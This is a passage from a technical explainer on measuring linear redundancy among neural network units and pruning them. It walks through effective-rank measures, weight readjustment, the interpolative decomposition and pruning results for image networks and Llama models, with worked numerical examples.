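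Suppose a layer of five units has eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 10, so the first two components explain 90% of the variance and the first three explain 96%.

| Measure | Directions counted | Width minus directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 5 | 0 |
| PCA, at most 5% unexplained | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, from singular values | 3.95 | 1.05 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.69 | 2.31 |
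| Participation ratio | 2.20 | 2.80 |

The PCA count of redundant units rises with the tolerance, from 1 at 1% to 2 at 5% and 3 at 15%. The participation ratio is 10²/(36 + 9 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 100/45.46 ≈ 2.2, and the largest eigenvalue contributes 36 of the 45.46 in the denominator.

The rank, the eigenvalue version of the effective rank and the participation ratio belong to a family of measures that Del Giudice derives from the Rényi entropy, ln(Σp_k^q)/(1 − q). The exponential of this entropy is the rank when q = 0, the entropy-based effective rank as q approaches 1, and the participation ratio when q = 2. A higher q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, so the rank is at least as large as the effective rank, which is at least as large as the participation ratio. A researcher who uses one of these measures doesn't have to choose a tolerance but still chooses q, which determines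 how much the small eigenvalues count.

Subtracting either smooth measure from the width does not give the number of removable units. Del Giudice shows an elongated three-dimensional ellipsoid with an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 and warns that this does not make it approximately flat. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a number of top components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance, which leaves 20–30% in the discarded directions. The measures are more useful for comparing layers than for deciding how many units to delete.

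### Units with equal and unequal variances

Layers of uncorrelated units are a simple test of these counts. No such unit is redundant, because its R² from the others is 0.

With 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, every eigenvalue is the same and each component explains 1% of the variance. The PCA method keeps 95 components and counts 5 units as redundant, although none are. This error grows with the size of the layer, reaching 50 units in a layer of 1,000. For the 100-unit layer, the participation ratio and the effective rank both correctly give 100 directions.

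All the measures fail if the units are uncorrelated and one has a variance of 1,900 while the other 99 have a variance of 1. The first component explains 95.05% of the total variance, so the PCA method keeps one component and counts 99 units as redundant. The participation ratio is 1.11, and the entropy-based effective rank is 1.53 from eigenvalues and 45 from singular values. These two measures don't use a threshold, but they still depend on the scale of the units.

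That scale is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its activations by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number leaves the network's output unchanged. Scaling down the high-variance unit by √1,900 in this way would reduce the PCA count from 99 to 5 without changing the function the network computes or any unit's R².

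Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation removes this dependence on scale, because it replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. The layer with one dominant unit then gives the same results as the layer with equal variances. Its participation ratio and effective rank rise to 100, but the PCA count still has 5 false positives because standardizing does not affect the tolerance.

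But standardizing also gives a nearly constant unit as much weight as the most active one. Suppose a layer has five copies of one signal and five of another, so that eight units are exactly redundant. These ten units each have variance 1, and the layer's other 90 units are unrelated, with variances of one millionth.

| Measure | Raw activations | Standardized activations |
|---|---|---|
| Units that PCA counts as redundant at 5% | 98 | 13 |
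| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 71 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.0 | 85 |

The standardized PCA count includes the 8 truly redundant units and 5 that the tolerance adds, so it is closer to the true number. The raw count may be closer to the number of units that an engineer can delete. If the 90 weak units have ordinary outgoing weights, replacing each with its mean would hardly affect the next layer. They would still not be redundant, because the other units cannot predict them. If their outgoing weights are very large, deleting them could do serious damage, which cannot be detected from the raw variances.

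Del Giudice recommends standardizing variables when their scales are arbitrary or not comparable, and otherwise deciding whether the largest variances should dominate. Activations fall between these cases because the next layer receives them at their actual scale but multiplies them by weights that can cancel that scale. If redundancy is defined by R², the count should use standardized activations. For compression, a researcher can instead multiply each unit's activations by the size of its outgoing weights. This makes the count independent of the rescaling described above.

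Constant units can't be standardized because their standard deviation is zero, but a researcher can set them aside and add them to the redundant count afterwards. A unit that is active on only a few inputs can be standardized, but two such units that happen to respond to the same input will look strongly correlated, so the count may vary a lot from one sample to another.

### Directions and units

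Each PCA component is generally a weighted sum of all the units, so keeping three components out of 256 does not identify three units to keep. Computing those three components still requires all 256 units.

The number of principal components limits how many units an engineer can remove. Suppose k of a layer's m units predict each of the others to within 5% of its variance. The total error is then at most 5% of the layer's variance. PCA finds the k directions with the least error, so it needs at most k components to meet the same tolerance. If PCA needs p components on the same data, an engineer can therefore remove at most m − p units at that tolerance.

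The limit can be well above the number of units that can actually be removed. Suppose 100 units each add independent noise, with variance 0.05, to one shared signal with variance 1. The first principal component explains 95.3% of the variance, because averaging over 100 units cancels most of the noise. A single kept unit predicts the others less accurately because it retains its own noise.

| Method | Units that count as redundant or removable |
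|---|---|
| Single-unit test at 5% | 100 |
| PCA count at 5% | 99 |
| Removal with total error of at most 5% of the layer's variance | 92 |
| Removal with error of at most 5% of each removed unit's variance | 80 |

An engineer has to keep 8 units to bring the layer's total error below 5%, and 20 to bring each removed unit's error below 5%. It doesn't matter which ones are kept, because all the units in this layer are equivalent, but in most layers it does, and the engineer needs a method that selects actual units.

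### Too few inputs

All these counts depend on the number of inputs. Del Giudice explains that eigenvalues computed from a sample are more spread out than the true ones, with the largest too large and the smallest too small. The layer therefore seems to have fewer directions than it really does, especially if the number of units is close to the number of inputs.

The Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the spread of the eigenvalues for uncorrelated units of equal variance, none of which is redundant. The table applies the law to the PCA count at a tolerance of 5%.

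| Width | Redundant count, unlimited inputs | Redundant count, 1,000 independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6 | 13 |
| 256 | 12 | 36 |
| 512 | 25 | 116 |

With 1,000 inputs, the count for unrelated units roughly triples each time the width doubles. Casper and colleagues used 1,000 test inputs in their smallest experiments, with a hidden layer of 128 units at standard width and 512 at four times that width. They look for redundancy that more than doubles when the width doubles, and having too few inputs could produce that growth even if the units were unrelated. Trained units are usually correlated, however, and the effect is weaker when a few directions carry most of the variance. It is also much weaker with more data, and with 50,000 independent inputs the count for 512 unrelated units would be about 31.

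The participation ratio has the same downward bias. Chun and colleagues show that for P inputs and Q units drawn at random from a much larger population, the measured ratio approximately satisfies

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true,

if all three quantities are large and the rows and columns have similar overall sizes. A researcher who records a whole layer needs to correct only for the inputs. If the layer's participation ratio is 200, a sample of 1,000 inputs gives about 167 and a sample of 200 inputs gives about 100.

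Chun and colleagues trace the bias to products in the calculation that use the same input or the same unit more than once. Their estimator leaves these products out, and one version corrects only for repeated inputs. In tests on brain recordings and on activations from a large language model, the corrected estimate did not depend on the sample size.

Noise can raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimensionality of a language model's token representations after averaging each token over many contexts. Because the number of contexts is limited, the averages retain some noise, which adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue and makes the spectrum look more even. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 among the models compared, so their uncorrected ratios were not comparable. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts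 into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages, since noise that is independent in the two halves averages out.

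## Removing redundant units and rewriting the next layer

To delete redundant units, an engineer has to decide which units to keep and how to change the next layer's weights so that the kept units replace the deleted ones. This section explains the weight change first, because a good choice of units leaves little error after that change.

### Removing one unit

Suppose that unit j satisfies z_j = α_0 + Σ_{k≠j} α_k z_k on every input in the dataset. Unit i of the next layer computes Σ_k V_ik z_k + c_i. Replacing z_j with its weighted sum turns this into

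Σ_{k≠j} (V_ik + V_ij α_k) z_k + (c_i + V_ij α_0).

Unit j no longer appears in the expression for the pre-activation of next-layer unit i, so the engineer can delete it, add V_ij α_k to the weight from each kept unit k to unit i, and add V_ij α_0 to unit i's bias. Shah and colleagues call this step readjustment. Every unit in the next layer has the same pre-activation as before on every input in the dataset, so the network's output does not change on those inputs.

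In the earlier ReLU layer, u3 = u1 + 2·u2. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 from u1, u2 and u3. If u3 is deleted, the weights from u1 and u2 are changed to 2.5 and 3 to compensate. On the input (1, 1), where the activations are 1, 1 and 3, the pre-activation is 5.5 both before and after the deletion. Without the weight changes, it would fall to −0.5. If u1 is deleted instead, the weights from u2 and u3 become −2 and 2.5, and the pre-activation is again 5.5.

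In a convolutional network, the next layer has a small grid of weights for each incoming feature map. The same multiplier α_k applies to the whole grid, because the relation holds at every position. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2022), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, write this as a matrix multiplication over the incoming feature maps. They look for linear relations among the pooled activations instead if a pooling layer shrinks the feature maps before the next layer.

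When the relation is only approximate, deleting unit j changes the pre-activation of unit i by V_ij times the residual. The average squared change, summed over the next layer, is the residual variance times the sum of unit j's squared outgoing weights. Deleting a poorly predicted unit with small outgoing weights can therefore change the next layer less than deleting a well-predicted unit with large ones.

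Shah and colleagues tested readjustment on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They shrank one layer by a quarter in each of 15 steps, to almost 1% of its original size. With readjustment, the inputs to the following layer changed by only about 2% in length. But they measured this on a single random input, so the result does not show how the error varies over a dataset.

### Removing several units at once

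The one-unit formula fails when two deleted units help predict each other. In the noisy example with u3 = u1 + u2 + noise, the regressions predict u1 as 0.909·u3 − 0.909·u2 and u3 as u1 + u2. If the engineer deletes u1 and u3 and keeps u2, each prediction depends on the other deleted unit. Dropping the missing terms would leave −0.909·u2 as the prediction of u1. Since u1 and u2 are uncorrelated, this prediction has an error variance of 1.83, compared with 1 for predicting u1 by its mean.

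Shah and colleagues solve for the deleted units together. Let J be the set of deleted units, H the set of kept units, and A the matrix of one-unit multipliers with zeros on its diagonal. With each unit's mean subtracted and the residuals ignored, the predictions for the deleted units are

z_J = A_JJ z_J + A_JH z_H,

where A_JJ holds the multipliers among deleted units and A_JH those from kept to deleted units. Solving for z_J gives

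z_J ≈ (I − A_JJ)⁻¹ A_JH z_H.

This derivation treats approximate predictions as exact equations, so the result might seem to be a rough approximation. In fact, it equals the direct least-squares regression of the deleted units on the kept ones. The proof uses the inverse-covariance formula A = I − D·P:

1. The formula gives I − A_JJ = D_J P_JJ and A_JH = −D_J P_JH. The diagonal matrix D_J cancels, which leaves the multipliers −P_JJ⁻¹ P_JH.
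2. Since P is the inverse of Σ, the product PΣ is the identity matrix, which has only zeros in the rows of J and the columns of H. Therefore P_JJ Σ_JH + P_JH Σ_HH = 0.
3. Rearranging gives −P_JJ⁻¹ P_JH = Σ_JH Σ_HH⁻¹, and the right-hand side is the standard formula for regressing the units in J on those in H.

In the noisy example, the joint formula gives u2 a multiplier of 0 for u1 and 1 for u3. Both are correct because u2 carries no information about u1 and is one part of u3.

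The joint formula fails if J contains both copies of a duplicated unit. Each copy's best prediction is the other copy with a multiplier of 1, so I − A_JJ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and no inverse. The equations only set the copies equal to each other, so they can't be used to rebuild either copy from the kept units. Near-duplicates cause a milder problem. For two deleted units, the formula divides by one minus the product of their multipliers for each other. If both multipliers are 0.999, the divisor is about 0.002, which magnifies any error in the estimated multipliers about 500 times.

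It is safer to choose the kept units first and regress the deleted ones on them directly. With B = Σ_JH Σ_HH⁻¹, and μ_J and μ_H for the units' mean activations, the next layer's new weights and biases are

V_H + V_J B and c + V_J(μ_J − B μ_H).

The regression requires inverting only the kept units' covariance matrix, so duplicates among the deleted units cause no problems. If the engineer deletes both copies of a signal that no kept unit carries, the regression has an R² of 0, so the engineer can see the loss in advance. Deleting units one at a time gives the same weights if the engineer repeats the regression after every deletion. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, credit this kind of reweighting to a 2015 pruning method by Mariet and Sra.

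Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*, use a variant called LIAR. LIAR fixes each regression's constant at the deleted unit's mean, which is the best constant only if the kept units' weighted sum averages zero. It also approximates the deleted units' outgoing weights as weighted sums of the kept units' outgoing weights. Readjustment doesn't need to do this, because the engineer already has the deleted units' weights. This approximation introduces no error if the kept units' outgoing weights span the next layer's input space, but that requires at least as many kept units as there are units in the next layer.

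### Choosing the units to keep

El Halabi and colleagues look for the k units to keep so that, after the best reweighting, the next layer's inputs change least. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 units out of 100. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time polynomial in the layer's width.

They use greedy selection instead, starting with no units and repeatedly adding the one that reduces the error most. Let F be the amount by which a set of kept units reduces the squared error, compared with keeping none. With k units, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the largest possible F. Here γ is between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if keeping more units never makes another unit more useful.

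Even with γ = 1, the guaranteed share is only 63%, far less than a 5% tolerance requires. El Halabi and colleagues prove a lower bound on γ, but it drops to zero if some set of 2k or fewer units in the layer is linearly dependent, so the guarantee can vanish in layers with exact redundancy. They add that no such set is likely to exist when there are more inputs than units, and that none did in their experiments.

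Greedy selection can choose the wrong units to keep. Suppose a layer has seven units. Three are copies of a signal x, three are copies of an independent signal y, and the seventh is x + y plus noise. The signals have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. We want to keep two units and reconstruct all seven from them. Greedy selection keeps the seventh unit first, because it explains about half the variance of each of the other six. It then keeps a copy of x, which leaves a total error of 0.27 in reconstructing the three copies of y. Keeping one copy of x and one of y would leave an error of only 0.1, from the noise in the seventh unit.

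Offergeld and colleagues regress each unit on the units ahead of it in the ordering, which leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with one another. The estimated damage from deleting the last ten units is therefore exactly the sum of ten separate estimates, even if some of the units are near-duplicates. Sorting the units by their one-unit scores is still a heuristic, and finding the best order is a combinatorial problem, just as finding the best subset is.

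### The interpolative decomposition

Chee and colleagues choose the units and calculate the multipliers in a single procedure. An interpolative decomposition approximates a matrix Z by Z_I T, where Z_I consists of k of its columns and the interpolation matrix T holds the multipliers that rebuild every column from those k. For a fully connected layer, the steps are:

1. Run a set of unlabelled inputs through the network and record the activation matrix Z.
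2. Keep the column with the greatest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Regress every other column on the kept columns and replace it with its residual.
4. Keep the column with the longest residual, and repeat step 3 until k columns remain.
5. Write each original column as a weighted sum of the kept ones, which gives T.
6. Delete the incoming weights of all the other units, and multiply T into the next layer's weights.

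Standard numerical software carries out steps 2 to 4 as a QR factorization with column pivoting. It reorders the columns so that the kept ones come first, then writes the reordered matrix as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R has zeros below its diagonal. If Q₁ is the first k columns of Q and Q₂ is the rest, the kept columns are Q₁R₁₁ and the deleted ones are Q₁R₁₂ + Q₂R₂₂, where R₁₁, R₁₂ and R₂₂ are blocks of R. Because Q₂ is perpendicular to Q₁, regressing the deleted columns on the kept ones without an intercept gives the multipliers R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂ and leaves the residual Q₂R₂₂.

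In the earlier table of three units and four inputs, the squared lengths of u1, u2 and u3 are 6, 2 and 18, so the procedure keeps u3 first. After regression on u3, the squared residual lengths of u1 and u2 are 2.44 and 0.61, so it keeps u1 next. The residual of u2 is then zero because u2 equals −0.5·u1 + 0.5·u3, and the procedure can stop with two units.

The procedure, like the PCA count, depends on the scale of the ReLU units, which is partly arbitrary. Multiplying u2 by ten would make it the first unit kept. The procedure also ignores the outgoing weights, unlike the greedy method of El Halabi and colleagues. In the seven-unit layer, it makes the same mistake as greedy selection because the sum has the largest variance.

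PCA would approximate Z more accurately for the same k, but each principal component mixes the units' outputs after the nonlinearity. A smaller layer would need a unit that computes this mixture as a nonlinear function of a single weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and in general no such unit exists. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is −1 on the input (0, 1), but a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number.

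Selecting columns avoids this difficulty because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Deleting a unit's column from the activation matrix has the same effect as deleting its incoming weights before the nonlinearity, and the kept units compute the same values as before. Offergeld and colleagues state the requirement equivalently: if an engineer changes to new directions and discards some, the rest must depend only on the kept units. PCA directions generally don't meet this requirement, so discarding some only lowers the rank of the next layer's weight matrix.

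PCA does work where no unit-by-unit nonlinearity intervenes. SliceGPT, a 2024 method used for comparison in *STAT* (Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), applies PCA to the vectors that pass between the blocks of a language model. Their normalization can be rewritten so that rotating the vectors before or after it gives the same result. But the method has to insert an extra matrix in each layer, which offsets part of the saving.

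Chee and colleagues can also choose k automatically, by stopping when the largest singular value of the residual matrix is at most a fraction ε of the largest singular value of Z. This rule can delete units that are not redundant within ε. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. None of them is redundant, but the shared mean dominates the largest singular value of Z, so with ε = 0.1 and many inputs the rule keeps only 4 units. In practice they use an estimate of the error that takes less computation, the ratio of the (k + 1)-th diagonal entry of R to the first. In the example this ratio never falls below 0.19, so all 100 units would be kept. An engineer who wants to delete only redundant units should subtract the means first and check each deleted unit's R².

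For a deep network, Chee and colleagues work from the first layer to the last. To decide how much to remove from each layer, they divide the estimated error by the computation saved, prune the layer with the lowest ratio, and recalculate the ratios of the later layers.

### Experiments on image networks

Shah and colleagues compared pruning with and without readjustment on AlexNet and on VGG16, a deeper image network. Both versions deleted units whose outputs could be predicted well from the other units. Whenever accuracy fell by more than 5 points, they retrained the network for up to 50 epochs, partly to imitate the original network's outputs. They either shrank each layer as far as possible before moving down to the next (top-down) or pruned every layer in turn by a limited amount (round-robin). The table gives the percentage of parameters removed at an accuracy loss of 4.2 to 6.4 points.

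| Network and dataset | Top-down, without readjustment | Top-down, with readjustment | Round-robin, without readjustment | Round-robin, with readjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| AlexNet, Caltech-256 | 37.3 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 91.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| VGG16, Caltech-256 | 46.5 | 65.1 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

Readjustment helped in three of the four top-down cases, by a large margin for AlexNet. It gave no gain in round-robin order, and the best compression on CIFAR-10 came without it. A likely reason is that retraining also repairs the damage from deletion, and this damage is easier to repair when the cuts are small and spread over all the layers. The two round-robin results for VGG16 on Caltech-256 match in every published figure, including accuracy, which is surprising for two separate runs and may be a copying error.

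The percentages of parameters removed are also a poor guide to speed. Fully connected layers contain 96% of AlexNet's parameters on CIFAR-10, while convolutional layers account for much of the computation. In the top-down run with readjustment that removed 97.6% of all parameters, the convolutional layers lost only 46.4% of theirs.

A pruned network that has been retrained can match the original's accuracy without being a compressed copy of it, so Chee and colleagues also measured how often the two networks assign the same label to a test image, whether or not the label is correct. Their results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 include magnitude pruning, which deletes units with small weights.

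| Network | Computation removed | Accuracy | Agreement with the original | Epochs of training after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolative decomposition | 50% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 60 |
| Interpolative decomposition plus low-rank factorization | 50% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 0 |
| Magnitude pruning | 50% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 200 |
| Independently trained, full size | 0% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 160 (from scratch) |

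The network pruned by interpolative decomposition disagrees with the original on about 270 of the 10,000 test images, while the magnitude-pruned network disagrees on about 685. Two unrelated networks disagree on about 700, so after magnitude pruning and retraining, the network matches the original's decisions only slightly better than an unrelated network would.

Some of this difference could come from the retraining, since the magnitude-pruned network was retrained for more than three times as many epochs. Chee and colleagues note that agreement falls quickly with long training at a high learning rate. Using the original order of the training data raised the magnitude-pruned network's agreement to 94.0%. But the network in the second row of the table was not retrained as a whole, and its agreement is still much higher than with magnitude pruning. Chee and colleagues also report that, before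 retraining, their method alone removed up to 35% of the computation on CIFAR-10 without loss of accuracy.

The advantage is smaller on ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes. After 10 epochs of retraining, the combination with low-rank factorization reached 90.9% agreement, while low-rank factorization alone reached 90.4%. By contrast, in a network that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, Chee and colleagues removed 95% of the computation without retraining or significantly changing accuracy. How much can be removed from a layer therefore depends heavily on the network and task, and they do not claim to predict it.

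### Extensions to language models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block has one wide hidden layer, so the interpolative decomposition applies to it directly. An attention block has several heads that each output many numbers per token, and engineers usually delete whole heads.

Flynn and colleagues adapt the decomposition to heads in two steps. They first stack each head's outputs into one long column and use pivoted QR to choose which heads to keep. The multipliers from this step would scale a head's entire output by one number, so Flynn and colleagues discard these multipliers and regress each output of the deleted heads on all the outputs of the kept ones. Both steps were necessary to preserve accuracy. In deep models, they also run the data through the partly pruned network again, so that each regression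 corrects for errors from earlier layers.

The STAT paper tests its method on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model with 6.74 billion parameters. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each actual next token, so lower values are better.

| Method | Parameters left (billions) | Perplexity | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.74 | 5.12 | |
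| STAT | 6.30 | 5.62 | 2 h 29 min, one A6000 GPU |
| STAT | 5.87 | 6.43 | 2 h 28 min, one A6000 GPU |
| SliceGPT | 6.11 | 6.25 | 44 min, one H100 GPU |
| SliceGPT | 5.70 | 7.24 | 44 min, one H100 GPU |
| LLM Surgeon | 5.39 | 6.18 | 17 h 8 min, four H100 GPUs |

LLM Surgeon uses gradients and prunes over many rounds. It removes the most parameters and has lower perplexity than STAT at 5.87 billion parameters, but it takes far more computation. Even STAT's lighter setting, which removes 6.5% of the parameters, raises perplexity by 10%. At least some of what STAT deletes is therefore not redundant, and readjustment can only partly compensate for its removal.

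Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of readjustment more cleanly, because they delete the same units and change only the repair. They start with LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2 7B, at a perplexity of 12.62 and remove half its parameters. They select the units with either LLM-Pruner or FLAP. FLAP also has its own repair, which replaces each deleted unit with its mean activation.

| Repair after deletion | Units selected by LLM-Pruner | Units selected by FLAP |
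|---|---|---|
| None | 112.4 | 52.7 |
| Mean activation only | 82.6 | 31.8 |
| Weighted sum of kept units (LIAR) | 44.0 | 25.4 |

Linear prediction from the kept units recovers some of what the mean misses. But perplexity is still at least twice the original model's, and question-answering accuracy improves only modestly. With FLAP's selection, average accuracy on seven common-sense benchmarks was 50.1% without repair and 52.3% with LIAR, compared with 66.1% for the original model.

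Experiments by Offergeld and colleagues show that it is important to consider deleted units jointly. Their method, Subspace Node Pruning, uses the same readjustment and the same estimate of each unit's effect on the loss as LLM Surgeon, but combines these estimates differently when several units are deleted. LLM Surgeon adds the individual estimates, so it can predict that deleting both copies of a duplicated unit would not increase the loss. The table gives perplexities for Llama-2 7B, with new measurements of the network taken at the start of each pruning round.

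| Rounds | Parameters set to zero | Subspace Node Pruning | LLM Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.89 | 7,237 |
| 1 | 30% | 19.14 | 4,791 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.49 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 30% | 8.27 | 12.13 |
| 5 | 50% | 19.00 | 7,986 |
| 40 | 50% | 14.88 | 15.67 |

With 40 rounds, the two methods perform almost equally, because LLM Surgeon removes few units at a time and remeasures the rest before removing more. With only one round, its errors are severe. Offergeld and colleagues also found that their method gave lower perplexity in 59 of 60 settings on OPT-125M, a much smaller model. These language models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not show how much the strongest current models could lose.

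### Whether the match holds on new inputs

Readjustment preserves the output only on inputs where the linear relation holds. In the three-unit layer, the original and reduced networks match exactly on all four inputs in the table, but the relation fails on the input (3, −1). On that input, deleting u3 and readjusting the weights changes the pre-activation of the receiving unit with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 from 3.5 to 7.5.

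The fitted multipliers partly reflect chance, as in the single-unit test, so the fit tends to look better on the old inputs than on new ones, even if both come from the same source. Choosing the units on the same data exaggerates the fit further. An engineer should therefore measure the error on inputs that weren't used to choose the units or fit the multipliers.

Chee and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new inputs. It covers a network with one hidden layer and a single output, and assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution on which the network will run. Let R₀ be the original network's average squared error and R_ID the average squared difference between the original and pruned outputs. The pruned network's average squared error is then at most

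R₀ + R_ID + 2√(R₀·R_ID) = (√R₀ + √R_ID)².

With high probability, R_ID is in turn at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to ε² and accounts for the error on the fitting inputs. The second accounts for new inputs and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of fitting inputs.

The second term is too large to be useful at realistic sizes. With 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, n would have to exceed about 27 million before the bound fell below the largest possible difference between the outputs. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that this term is probably loose, because its proof allows for any network of that size, not only those made from subsets of the existing units. In their experiments, they pruned with 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet.

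They also tested inputs unlike those used for fitting. They took a VGG16 network trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, left one class out of the pruning data, and removed half the computation without retraining. Accuracy on the missing class fell by only a few percentage points. Magnitude pruning destroyed almost all accuracy on that class, and retraining on the other nine restored accuracy on those nine but not on the missing one. The change of inputs was moderate, since images of the missing class presumably contain edges, textures and shapes that also occur in the other nine.

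Offergeld and colleagues estimated the relations among units in ResNet-50, another image network, from random noise instead of images. Their readjustment still preserved more accuracy than Intra-Fusion, a competing repair method. Some of the relations must therefore hold well beyond natural images, perhaps because they come from the weights.

Verification requires a stronger guarantee, a bound on the error for every input in a given region. Chau and colleagues, for instance, replace units with weighted sums so that verification software has a smaller network to check. The change in a receiving unit's pre-activation always equals the deleted unit's outgoing weight times its residual, so a bound on the residual also bounds the change.

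In the three-unit layer, let x₁ range from 0 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The residual of u3 is always between −2 and 0, so with an outgoing weight of 2 the pre-activation changes by at most 4. Verification software often cannot find such exact limits in a wide network. A simpler calculation uses only the separate ranges of the units, which are 0 to 3 for u1, 0 to 1 for u2 and 0 to 5 for u3. It gives wider limits of −5 and 5 for the residual because it includes combinations of activations that never occur together.

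Later layers make the limits on the error even looser. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two activations, but each weight matrix can multiply the length of that difference by up to its largest singular value, and the limits must cover the worst case in every layer. They can therefore be much larger than the errors that Chau and colleagues measured on unseen images.

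## What makes units linearly dependent

A linear relation among units holds for every input if it follows from the weights alone, but may fail on another dataset if it depends on the data. Some dependence exists before training, so a researcher who finds redundancy in a trained network needs to know how much an untrained one would have.

### Layers wider than their input

With the means subtracted, a layer's matrix of pre-activations is its matrix of inputs multiplied by the weights, so its rank cannot exceed the number of inputs. If a layer expands 4,096 inputs to 14,336 units, at least 10,240 of its pre-activations are redundant, whatever the weights and the dataset. The limit is lower if the inputs are themselves linearly dependent. For example, if 96 of the 4,096 inputs are redundant on the dataset, the rank is at most 4,000.

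The nonlinearity breaks this dependence. If 100 ReLU units receive a single input x and switch on at different values of x, their pre-activations have rank 1, but 101 well-placed inputs are enough to give their activations rank 100, because each unit's activation bends at a different point. Approximate linear relations remain, however. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the activations of units that switch on at 0.50 and 0.51 have a correlation of 0.9998.

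If a ReLU unit is active on every input in the dataset, its activation equals its pre-activation, so the rank limit still applies to it. Suppose 6,000 of the 14,336 units are active on every input. Apart from constants, they are all linear functions of the same 4,096 numbers, so at least 1,904 of them are redundant. As in the earlier three-unit layer, a new input that switches some of them off can break the linear relations among them.

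### Dependence that holds for every input

In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts studies redundancy that follows from the weights. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with one input, one output and h hidden tanh units computes

f(x) = d + Σ a_i tanh(b_i x + c_i),

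where b_i is the incoming weight of unit i, c_i its bias, a_i its outgoing weight and d the output's bias. The network is reducible if at least one of four conditions holds, and each condition comes with a way to remove a unit without changing the function.

| Condition | How to remove unit i | Is unit i linearly redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| a_i = 0 | Delete it | Only if other units happen to predict it |
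| b_i = 0 | Add a_i·tanh(c_i) to the output's bias | Yes, it is constant |
| b_i = b_j and c_i = c_j | Add a_i to a_j | Yes, it equals unit j |
| b_i = −b_j and c_i = −c_j | Subtract a_i from a_j | Yes, it equals minus unit j |

A zero outgoing weight only makes a unit prunable, while the other three conditions all produce linear redundancy. The conditions extend to networks with several inputs and outputs if b_i and a_i are vectors.

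Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network of this kind is reducible exactly when fewer hidden units could compute the same function. It follows that a linear relation among tanh units can hold on every input only if one of the units is constant or two of them have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. Suppose a group of units satisfies such a relation, and build a network in which each has an outgoing weight of 1. The relation allows one unit to be replaced by the others, so the network is reducible. Since no outgoing weight is zero, the group must contain a constant unit or a pair with equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. A relation like u3 = u1 + 2·u2 among three non-constant tanh units, no two of them equal or opposite, can therefore hold on a finite dataset but not on every input.

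ReLU units can be linearly dependent in more ways. Two units whose incoming weights and biases differ only by a positive factor have proportional activations, so each is redundant given the other. Two units whose incoming weights and biases are negatives of each other are not redundant as a pair. With Gaussian inputs and no biases, each explains only 22% of the other's variance. But ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so without biases the difference between their activations is a linear function of the layer's input. If such a layer has 10 inputs and 11 of these opposite pairs, the 11 differences must be linearly dependent, so at least one of the 22 units is a linear combination of the others on every input.

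Farrugia-Roberts notes that only a vanishingly small fraction of weight settings are reducible, and random initial weights almost never are. Training might favour reducible settings because they are simpler, but he leaves open how often trained networks come close to them.

### The baseline for an untrained layer

Random weights can produce a great deal of approximate redundancy, even though exact relations are unlikely. To see how much, suppose the d inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit with random weights w and no bias computes ReLU(w·x). Rescaling w to length 1 changes only the scale of the activation, so we can treat z = w·x as a standard normal variable.

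The calculation uses Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins 1, z, z² − 1 and whose members are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, use the same expansion to study how very wide networks train. Because the terms are uncorrelated, each one accounts for a separate share of the variance of ReLU(z):

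1. ReLU(z) has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
2. The linear term is z/2. Its variance is 1/4, or 73.3% of the total.
3. The quadratic term is (z² − 1)/(2√(2π)). Its variance is 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, or 23.3% of the total.
4. Terms of degree four and above hold the remaining 3.3%.

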